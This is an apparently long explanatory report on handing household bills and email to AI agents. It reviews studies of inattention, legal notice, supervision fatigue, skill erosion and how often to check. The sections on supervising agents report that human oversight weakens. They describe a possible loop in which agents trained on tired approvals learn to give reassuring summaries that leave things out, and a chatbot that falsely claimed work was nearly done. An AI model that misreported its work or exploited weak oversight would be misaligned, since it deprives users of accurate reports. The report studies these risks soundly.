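Automatic payments mostly arrive on time, but people who stop looking at their bills tend to use a little more electricity and keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want. Economists have measured this in the records of millions of customers, who all used arrangements much simpler than an AI agent, such as direct debit. Ignoring notices is also legally risky, because a company can often hold people to a message that reached their inbox, even if they never read it.

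### Electricity and water

Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether people use more electricity once they no longer have to look at the bill. According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015), he had more than 14 million monthly household records from one South Carolina utility, covering 1994 to 2010. He compared the change in customers' use after they signed up for automatic payment with the change among customers who hadn't. This controls for lasting differences between the two groups, such as home size, and for anything that affected everyone, such as a hot summer.

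Households used 4.0% more electricity after signing up for automatic bill payment, and businesses up to 8.1% more. Low-income customers who joined a scheme that spread their costs evenly over the year used 6.7% more. Even customers who read these level bills learn little from them about last month's use.

The effect is small for any one household, roughly $4 on a $100 bill. The extra spending isn't all waste, since people presumably enjoyed the additional heating or cooling. The comparison also doesn't fully rule out other causes. For example, a family might set up automatic payment when a baby arrives, and the baby would raise their electricity use anyway.

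Lott (2017), in *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation*, found a similar but smaller effect among water customers around Reno, Nevada, who used 2–3% more water after signing up for automatic payment and 1% more after switching to paperless bills. The increase was about the same in cheap and expensive homes, which Lott takes as a sign of inattention rather than rising income.

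Lott used a merger of two Reno water utilities to test the same idea in reverse. One group of households began to receive bills that explained the prices better, while the other group had already been getting that information. The first group cut its water use by more than 3% relative to the second. These households hadn't chosen the new bills, so a change in their lives, such as a baby or a new job, is less likely to explain the drop.

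Lott's result for droughts is closer to a missed event. When the utility asked customers to save water voluntarily, those on automatic payment used a further 6% more than the others. They may have stopped opening anything the utility sent and missed the request, or they may have cared less about the drought.

### Subscriptions and expired cards

On a card statement, a forgotten subscription looks the same as a wanted one. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, told the two apart by looking at what happened when a card expired or its owner lost it. The subscriber then usually has to enter the new card's details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

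The records came from a large American card network and covered ten services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. The final sample had 635,021 subscriptions, with the card replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, the services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers. In the two months around a card replacement, they lost 8% a month. The drop came when the card was replaced, whether at 6, 12 or 18 months, so it wasn't caused by people tiring of a service after a fixed time.

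Some people might have moved the subscription to another card. But spending on groceries and petrol returned fully to its earlier level, which suggests people were using the new card much as they had used the old one.

To estimate what this was worth to the sellers, Einav and colleagues modelled a subscriber who cancels when a service is no longer worth its price, but only in months when they think about it. They estimated the chance of thinking about it in an ordinary month at 18% on average. At that rate, someone who no longer wants a service has a 9% chance of paying for a whole year without reconsidering (0.82 to the power of 12). For the most neglected of the ten services, the monthly chance was 4.5%, which raises the chance of paying for a whole year to about 58%.

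According to this model, inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200%. Subscribers to one service kept it for an average of 14.2 months, but would have kept it for 3.9 months if they had been fully attentive.

The records can't show whether people forgot to cancel or found cancelling too much trouble. A model in which subscribers always pay attention but dislike the effort of cancelling fits the data nearly as well, and puts the average revenue gain at 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, though they call their evidence for this circumstantial. Some people may have lost a subscription they wanted because they didn't notice the payment had failed. About a fifth of the accounts that went two months or more without paying later came back.

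The estimates also don't account for how automatic renewal affects who subscribes in the first place. In a newspaper experiment that Einav and colleagues cite, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some people expect to forget to cancel. For existing subscribers, the inattention model predicts that requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue.

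### Late fees and card debt

Automatic payment is very good at preventing forgotten payments, the most obvious kind of missed event. Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, followed about 243,000 new British credit cards. Late fees were most common in the first month and then fell sharply. The whole decline came from people who set up automatic payment after being charged a fee and then almost never incurred another. Those who kept paying by hand still had about a 20% chance of another fee each month.

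The people who kept paying late had less card debt than those who automated their payments, so lack of money doesn't explain the late payments. Each fee was only £12, but a late payment could also raise the card's interest rate and damage the owner's credit record. Setting up automatic payments takes a few minutes and greatly benefits people who regularly forget.

The cost depends on how much the automatic payment covers. Many people set it to the card company's minimum, which is often little more than the month's interest, though they can still pay extra by hand. In *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021) matched 3,311 British cards that switched to automatic minimum payments with cards that had similar balances, spending and interest rates but didn't switch. They compared the six months before the switch with the six months after.

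After cardholders switched to automatic minimum payments, missed payments fell from about 12% a month to 1%. But payments between the minimum and the full balance also fell, from about 40% of the total to 10%. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that repayments fell by about 40% overall, or £148 a month, though their estimate is on a logarithmic scale, where −0.4 means a drop of about 33%. In their simulations, the extra interest outweighed the late fees avoided, and people who switched could have saved about 20% of their interest and fees by not doing so.

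Sakaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about attention, so their result may not show that people forget a debt once something else is paying it. A separate experiment suggests another cause. In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024) randomly hid the automatic-minimum option from some of 40,708 British cardholders setting up payments on a new card. Hiding the option cut the share who chose it from 36.9% to 9.6%, but after six months the cardholders it was hidden from had debts no smaller than the others'.

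Many of them chose a fixed amount barely above the minimum, or cut back on the extra payments they made by hand. Others set up no automatic payment and missed more payments as a result. Bank records for some of the cardholders showed that half had run out of ready cash at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card. People short of cash may know exactly what they owe. The experiment is stronger than the matched comparison because it assigned people at random, but it looked at new cards, while the matched comparison looked at people who switched later. Together, the two studies suggest that inattention explains less of the debt than the first study implies.

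### Investors who looked more often

Automated investment advice seems to have the opposite effect on attention. D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) found that investors logged in to their accounts more often after adopting a program that built portfolios to suit their existing holdings. Those who had held too few different investments ended up with less volatile portfolios and better returns.

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, also found that employees whose savings plans offered automated advice paid more attention and traded more. The program only made proposals, which employees could ignore, and alerted them when their portfolios drifted too far from the target. After the alerts, they kept their portfolios closer to that target.

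The difference from a direct debit may be that these programs gave people something to look at and, in the savings plans, a decision to make. The investors had also chosen to sign up, perhaps because they had just become interested in their savings. More logins don't necessarily mean better understanding, since some people log in because they are worried.

There is less evidence on whether such services make people feel calmer. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, a study of a Vanguard service that combines software with human advisers, mentions peace of mind but cites earlier work for it. If Vanguard's customers do feel calmer, it may be partly because they can call a person.

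### A text message on the day

If people lose money because they aren't looking, a message at the right moment ought to help. British banks provided a large test of this with overdrafts, which happen when customers spend more than is in their account. In 2017, charges for overdrafts and unpaid items (payments the bank refuses because there isn't enough money) came to about £2.6 billion, according to Boston College's *Banking on a timely warning*.

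In *Sending out an SMS*, Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which major banks automatically signed customers up for text alerts. The most useful alerts went out after an account became overdrawn but in time for the customer to avoid the charge. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, had earlier studied weaker forms of information. In that study, *Message received?*, Hunt, Kelly and Garavito used data from two banks to compare annual account summaries with text alerts and banking apps that customers had signed up for themselves.

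| What customers received | Change in charges |
|---|---|
| Annual summary | None |
| Text alerts or an app, by choice | Down 5–8% (unarranged overdrafts) |
| Both text alerts and an app, by choice | Down 24% (unarranged overdrafts) |
| Automatic same-day alerts | Down 17–19% (unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items) |
| Automatic same-day alerts | Down 4–8% (overdrafts arranged in advance) |
| Automatic early warnings | No statistically significant further change |

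The figures for automatic alerts are the most reliable, because people who sign up for alerts themselves are probably keener than others to avoid charges. *Sending out an SMS*, an earlier FCA paper with the same title as the experiments, found that only 3–8% of customers had signed up for them. It also found that people who rarely ran up charges could avoid up to half of them with automatic alerts, while heavy users still paid most of theirs.

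People acted on the alerts quickly. The FCA reports that customers who got an alert cleared 71% more overdrafts during the daylight hours of the first day, often by moving money from savings. The FCA's *Occasional Paper No. 40*, on a trial with more than a million customers, adds that those surveyed did not find the messages distracting or annoying. One of the alerts saved customers an average of only 28 to 45 pence a month.

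So a short message can bring people's attention back, at least for a day. But customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using savings or cheaper credit they already had, and the alerts achieved less than half of that possible saving. A message about one problem can also cause another. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite a study in which reminders about credit card bills reduced late fees but led people to pay more in overdraft fees.

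The banks also had an easier job than Helen's agent. An account is either overdrawn or it isn't, and nearly everyone wants to avoid the charge, so the banks didn't have to judge whether the message was worth sending.

### When only the agent has read the notice

An overdraft alert is useful only if it reaches the person, but a legal notice can take effect even if it doesn't. This has long been settled law for human agents. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, a notice given to an agent who has authority to receive it counts as notice to the principal, the person the agent acts for. A fact the agent knows also counts as known to the principal if it matters to the agent's duties. If Helen paid a secretary to open her post, a rent increase would still apply if the secretary forgot to mention it.

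The rule stops people from avoiding bad news by hiring someone else to read it. Its main exception is for an agent who secretly works against the principal. Even then, the law may protect an outsider who dealt with the agent in good faith.

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because the Restatement requires an agent to be a person in law and treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Helen might therefore argue that she can't be treated as knowing about a notice just because her software processed it. For ordinary email that argument would probably fail, because the message reached her own inbox.

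Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, a person can legally receive an electronic message "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". Unless the parties agree otherwise, a person receives a message when it enters a system they use for such messages and can retrieve it from, in a form the system can process. The Act also allows automated systems to form a contract without anyone reviewing what they did. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute them.

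The legal effect of a message doesn't always depend on receipt alone. Some rules depend on what a person actually knew, and these are harder to apply to software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trader knew that automated cryptocurrency trades rested on a mistake about the price. It looked at what the programmer had known, because the program could only do what he had written it to do. That approach is hard to apply to Helen, who didn't write her agent and can't predict what it will do with a given email.

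The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 generally lets companies replace paper notices with electronic ones if the customer agrees, but it excludes notices that a utility is cutting off service, that a tenant faces eviction from their main home, or that health insurance is ending. Helen may well receive such a notice on paper, where her agent can't see it.

### An internet bill that went up by $15

Suppose Helen's internet company emails her on 1 March to say that her price will rise from $59 to $74 a month on 1 April, and that she can leave without a fee until 31 March. Her agent files the email as routine and pays $74 in both April and May. Helen finds out in June and wants the extra $30 back.

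A customer who wants to dispute a price rise she missed in her email would first need to check whether her contract lets the company change the price and give notice by email. If it allows both, the company can show that the message entered the inbox she uses, which counts as receipt under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. A court might still ask whether the email was clear. She would have a better case if the price rise was hidden under the subject line "Exciting news about your account" than if the email stated the new price at the top.

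The company would then point out that she kept using the service and paid the new price. Helen could reply that she never agreed, because her agent made the payment. She would probably lose, because she had authorised the agent to pay her bills and the company had no way of knowing that she hadn't seen the amount. Any claim against the agent's maker would depend on its terms of service and on consumer law where she lives.

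Helen's position would be stronger if the company had only changed the terms on its website. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court held that customers have no duty to keep checking a company's site for changes to their contract. But if her agent had visited the page and read the new terms, the company might argue that she had notice, and it would then matter whether what the agent read counts as her knowledge.

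In the European Union, an internet company must generally give customers a month's notice of such a change and tell them about any right to leave free of charge. Customers who have that right get at least a month from the notice to use it, but they can miss the deadline if the notice sits unread in a folder.

Consumer regulators have concentrated more on making subscriptions easy to cancel. The US Federal Trade Commission finalised a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for regular reminders to subscribers. A reminder helps little if the subscriber's AI agent reads it and decides not to pass it on.

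### A direct debit doesn't judge

Helen's old direct debit would have paid the $74 too. It applied a fixed rule, without assessing whether $15 a month was worth mentioning. But it would have left the company's email in her inbox, where she might have come across it while looking for something else. She lost that chance because her agent took over the inbox as well as the payment.

Unlike a direct debit, an agent could also compare the new bill with the old one, notice that the introductory discount had ended, and ask Helen before 31 March whether she wanted to switch. It could flag a subscription she hadn't used since the summer. If agents did this reliably, their owners could watch their bills less closely and still spend less than people who pay by hand. The studies of automatic payment can't show whether this will happen, because those systems didn't select what to report.

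In the subscription study, many people reconsidered a service only when their card expired and they had to enter a new number. An agent with access to the new card could update every subscription, so its owner would lose that prompt to reconsider them.

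## Does delegation free human attention or use it up?

Delegation can free attention or use it up, depending largely on how much of the agent's work a person still has to read and judge. People report having more time when they hand over routine jobs, but those who supervise AI all day report being more tired. Some researchers also think that long use of agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, but few have measured this. Nearly all the evidence comes from offices, hospitals and programming. We have so far found no study that tracks the attention of people who use personal agents at home.

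### Saving time and feeling more capable

The best argument for delegation is errands like Megan Roszak's, where handing over the task saves time and leaves little to check. OpenClaw's users on Reddit were much happier about the time it saved than about the effort of supervising it.

Estimates of AI's productivity gains in paid work vary widely. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. The gain for the whole economy was only 1.1%, which would fit with people using AI for about 3% of their working hours. A March 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, but found benefits in customer service and software development.

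People are also poor judges of how much time they save. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20–24% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The misjudgement is more likely to have lasted, because a job can feel shorter when someone else does the tedious parts.

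Some people say they gain more than time from using AI. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot every day. Participants recorded short videos of themselves using it, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. They most often said that AI had made them feel more able to shape their own lives. A woman the researchers call Valerie, who works in budgeting, said that finishing sooner let her take "two hour lunches" with colleagues instead of rushing back to her desk. This is a good outcome of delegation because the attention she saved went to other people.

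The same participants worried about becoming dependent. Valerie feared that AI could become too convenient and make it harder for her to improve herself. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, said he had stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Most participants had reservations like these but did not plan to change how they used AI.

Participants also kept using AI after serious failures. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. Another participant, Lila, often got stuck revising one email over and over with AI, then blamed herself for the wasted time. Someone's continued use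 of an AI system is therefore weak evidence that it saves them effort.

Beacock and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not measure whether participants could do more than before. They acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. They deliberately chose heavy users, and their sponsor was Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which makes one of the chatbots. They collected their data between April and July 2025, before agents were widespread. Chatbot users normally read each answer, so the participants had handed over a lot of drafting and thinking but not the job of keeping watch.

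### Tired from supervising

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, named the opposite experience "brain fry". *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, reports their survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had at some point felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing it "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or slower decisions.

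The 14% figure is hard to interpret. The question covered any time in the past, so one bad afternoon counted as much as months of exhaustion. Respondents also had to judge whether AI had caused their fatigue, which is difficult to know after a long day.

The comparison between kinds of work is more useful. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting text written by a language model as an example of high oversight, and an agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. Helen's use of her agent would mostly have counted as low oversight before she started checking its digest against her inbox.

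Oversight may not have caused the extra fatigue, though. People with demanding jobs may have more AI output to check and also be more tired for other reasons, and a single survey can't separate these effects. The same applies to the finding that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. Boston Consulting Group also has a commercial interest in the answer, because Bedard recommends reorganising work and the firm advises companies on how to do that.

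The survey also partly supports the view that delegation frees attention. Axios reports that using AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks can reduce brain fry. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but reported productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more.

Bedard's explanation is that people were getting much more done but faced "too many decisions to make". This would explain how someone can save time and still end the day exhausted. When Helen answered her own mail, the messages that needed thought came mixed with easy ones, such as a dental appointment to confirm. Her agent now handles the easy ones and passes on only the messages that need a decision, so she gets no rest between them. Ten of those decisions might tire her more than an hour of ordinary mail did.

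People may also take on more when the work takes less effort. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology company, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. AI increased employees' workloads, they processed more information, and the boundary between work and the rest of their lives weakened. The researchers concluded that AI was intensifying work instead of freeing up time and mental space. Unlike the survey, this study followed people over time, but it covered only one company, so we can't tell what would have happened there without AI.

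Helen might give herself more errands when she finishes early, even though nobody else assigns them. Roszak's neglected returns used to cost her money but took very little of her attention. An agent that pursues every return, refund and price match will save its owner more money, but each errand may add a question to answer or another line to read in the digest.

### Approving less and interrupting more

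The best data on how people's supervision changes with experience come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

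Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and half of all turns are shorter than about 45 seconds.

These two trends are compatible, even though one looks like less supervision and the other like more, because interrupting partly takes the place of refusing permission. Someone who approves each step by hand can stop a mistake by refusing, so they seldom need to interrupt. If they let the agent run without asking, they have to interrupt when they see it going wrong. The two figures also count different things, so a person can approve everything automatically for a whole session and still interrupt one turn in eleven.

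Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It also gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed new users towards approving each step. People who disliked the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, in which case the figures would partly reflect who stayed rather than how anyone changed.

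Not every interruption was a sign of vigilance. In 32% of cases, people stepped in to correct the agent or provide missing technical context. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

Experienced users answered fewer requests but may have spent longer watching the agent, so the data do not show whether they spent less attention overall. A separate Anthropic analysis found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so for many of them directing an agent has become a large part of the job.

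Later figures suggest that users give some approvals little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

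That decline is good evidence that supervising uses up attention within a single session. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. That check has been the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans since August 2026, so many users no longer have to make the choice that the February figures describe.

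It is also unclear how far programmers' habits apply to a household. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. Many programmers are also at the keyboard while the agent works. Helen's agent mostly works while she is at her job or asleep, so she can't switch from approving its actions to interrupting it unless she watches it.

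### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising agents does people more lasting harm than tiredness, which goes away with rest. The paper sums up this claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, so it builds its argument from earlier research and reports no new data.

According to this argument, an overseer needs to understand the task, keep track of what the agent is doing, and be willing to question it. People keep these abilities by using them, and they use them less once an agent does the work. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the out-of-the-loop problem in older automation. They expect agents to make it worse, because agents produce long streams of plans and actions faster than anyone can review them.

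They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to judge or train AI systems, but a tired overseer approves quickly, especially when the explanation reads smoothly. If a company treats these approvals as a sign of good work, its agents may come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which people will then examine even less. Helen might give a thumbs-up to short, reassuring digests and complain about long ones. A company that trained its agent on her reactions could unintentionally end up with one that leaves more out.

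This loop is the most original part of the argument and has the least evidence. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop. They support it with research in which people preferred flattering AI models, and with a study of real conversations in which people gave good ratings to exchanges that had distorted their beliefs or values. Those findings show that approval is a poor measure of quality, but not that agents have already adapted to tired supervisors.

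Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that people evaluate search results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder. But Claude Code's users seem to have adapted to some extent, by giving up step-by-step approval and stepping in at other moments. However, in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects programmers caught.

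Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated agents good enough to do without it. Whether the objection holds depends on which mistakes remain as agents improve. Losing the ability to catch typing errors hardly matters if agents stop making them, but losing practice is a serious problem if the remaining mistakes are rare ones that only a practised person would recognise.

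### Accepting a wrong answer

To show that AI use erodes an ability, researchers would have to test what people can do without AI, let some of them use it for months, and then test everyone again. Much of the research that people cite as evidence of erosion measures something else, often how people behave while AI is available.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from using a tool for part of a problem, as people do with a calculator. They studied it with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

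In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

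People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having a chatbot also made people more confident (77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake without help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although the effect was probably larger on the questions where people consulted the chatbot.

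Across three experiments with 1,372 people in total, faulty AI answers still lowered accuracy when people had little time, or when they were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each one. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

None of this shows that people's reasoning erodes, because Shaw and Nave observed each person over a handful of questions and did not test whether anyone reasoned worse afterwards. They also note that deferring to a system with a better record can be sensible. Their chatbot is also a poor model of an agent that is usually right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a later experiment, found that people became less willing to admit ignorance when they had AI advice. It has the same limitation, because the researchers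 chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong.

### Skills people lost, and skills they fear losing

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but once they lost access they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Random assignment makes this strong evidence of a short-term effect, but it is weaker evidence of a lost skill, since people may have tried less hard after getting used to instant answers.

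Longer studies tend to have weaker designs or use less direct measures. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a four-month study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people wrote essays with generative AI, with a search engine or with no help. The more help people had, the less connectivity there was between regions of their brains, and those using AI also did worse on measures of language and behaviour. But an easier task should require less brain activity, so the reduced activity doesn't by itself show that people have become less able.

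*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses the most direct measurement over time, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI that helps spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

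Critics have raised serious doubts about whether the AI caused this drop. The patients examined before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

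In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues followed a radiation oncology service for a year after it began using AI. The software, which they call RadPlan, drafts plans for directing radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The researchers worked with 42 people: 15 doctors, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who prepare the plans) and 8 hospital administrators. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which participants explained their thinking aloud as they worked.

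RadPlan made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better, but within a few months some clinicians were uneasy. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often.

Most of the evidence of lost skill in this study is self-reported. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. The researchers also observed some changes directly. One dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's suggestion. In an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists took longer to make a plan without AI than they used to. With so few people and no comparison group, these findings are enough to justify a proper test but not to establish that skills declined.

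Not all clinicians deferred to RadPlan. Some examined unusual cases more carefully because they expected it to do badly on them. One made at least one plan a week without AI to stay in practice, and another had colleagues guess RadPlan's output before running it. During the year, the researchers also added a feature that showed who had made earlier decisions and why, so the study doesn't show what effect a year of RadPlan alone would have had.

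Mitchell and colleagues cite the radiation study and the colonoscopy study to support their claim that oversight weakens the overseer. The radiation study is not fully independent support, because Passi helped write both it and their position paper. In both studies, specialists used AI to do their own jobs. Neither study tested whether months of supervising an agent make a person worse at supervising.

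It is also unclear which skill Helen would lose. She will still know that she wants her children collected on time, but she might get worse at arguing with a landlord or comparing internet contracts. She rarely did either before she had an agent, and perhaps not very well.

### When an agent answers a friend

Giving attention to a bill has no value in itself, and most people would be glad to avoid it, but a friend often wants the attention. If an old friend writes to Helen about a bad week and her agent replies with advice, Helen saves ten minutes, but the friend might have valued those ten minutes of her attention more than the advice.

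Experiments suggest that people mind when they learn that a friend had help writing to them. In 2023, the communication researchers Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine writing to a good friend and then showed them the friend's reply. People who learned that AI had helped with the reply thought the friend had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. Help from another person had similar effects, so people seem to object less to AI than to a friend handing over the work.

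The result can be the reverse when people don't know about the help. Also in 2023, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues published two randomised experiments on the short replies that messaging apps suggest. People who used the suggestions wrote faster and more positively, and their conversation partners rated them as closer and more cooperative. But people who suspected a partner of using suggested replies rated that partner worse.

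Together, the experiments suggest that a personal agent could make Helen seem warmer as long as nobody suspects she is using one. That may be hard to hide from close friends, who know how she writes and will mention things from earlier messages that she never read. The friend in the first experiment was imaginary, and both sets of experiments looked at brief exchanges, so they can't show whether months of answers from an agent would make a real friendship less close.

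Beacock and colleagues' interviews cover longer periods but have no comparison group. Several participants felt AI had helped them communicate, especially when the stakes were high. Charmaine, in Singapore, used it to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and said male colleagues had begun to take her more seriously. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Her chatbot had taken over that role, but she may already have been distant from her friends before it did.

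In all of these cases, the person using AI knew about the conversation. If an agent reads and answers mail on its own, the person may not even know the conversation happened. If it sends the old friend a kind reply and files the exchange as handled, the friend will believe that Helen knows about the bad week, but Helen won't think to ask about it when they next meet.

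## How often should a person check, and when should an agent interrupt?

A person should check more often when more important events go unreported or when delay does more harm, and less often when a check takes longer. An agent should interrupt when the expected harm from waiting is greater than the harm from interrupting. Researchers worked out both rules decades before anyone had a personal agent, and applying them to Helen takes simple arithmetic. Finding the right numbers is harder, because she doesn't know how often her agent leaves out something important or how much that will harm her.

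### The best time between checks

Suppose Helen has no agent yet and has stopped reading her mail. Going through the inbox takes her 5 minutes. An important message arrives every five days on average, and each day she doesn't know about it adds 50 minutes of work, such as phone calls to rearrange things. These numbers are invented.

Call the cost of a check c, the number of important unreported events per day r, the cost of each day's delay k, and the number of days between checks T. Checking costs c/T a day, since each check covers T days. An event can arrive at any point between two checks, so on average it waits for half the interval, T/2. With r events a day, delay costs rkT/2 a day. The total is:

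cost per day = c/T + rkT/2

As T gets longer, checking costs less and delay costs more. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(rk))

With c = 5, r = 0.2 and k = 50, T is one day. Helen then loses 10 minutes a day, half to checking and half to delay.

Now suppose she gets an agent that reports 90% of important events as soon as they arrive. The rate of unreported events, r, falls to 0.02, and T rises to about 3.2 days. Unreported events are a tenth as common, but because of the square root she can wait only about three times as long between checks. Her daily loss falls to 3.2 minutes, not counting the time she spends reading the agent's reports.

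Engineers use the same reasoning for machines with hidden faults. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* weighs the cost of each check against the loss for each unit of time a fault goes undetected. According to *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies*, finding the exact best interval between checks requires knowing how failures are distributed over time, so simple approximations are useful.

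In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) worked out a more general procedure for someone supervising a process, who takes a reading, resets the controls and then decides how long to wait before the next reading. The procedure estimates the value of a reading before the supervisor takes it.

People don't seem to follow such a rule naturally. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each look at it. People tended to avoid long intervals between looks, even when those were best. Research on complacency found that people also check too little, but mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Helen could make both mistakes, checking too often on a quiet Sunday and not at all in a busy week.

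The formula also assumes that each check finds every important message. If Helen overlooks half of them each time, an important message waits an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and she should check every 1.8 days instead of every 3.2. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a general version of this problem, in which checks can fail and take time.

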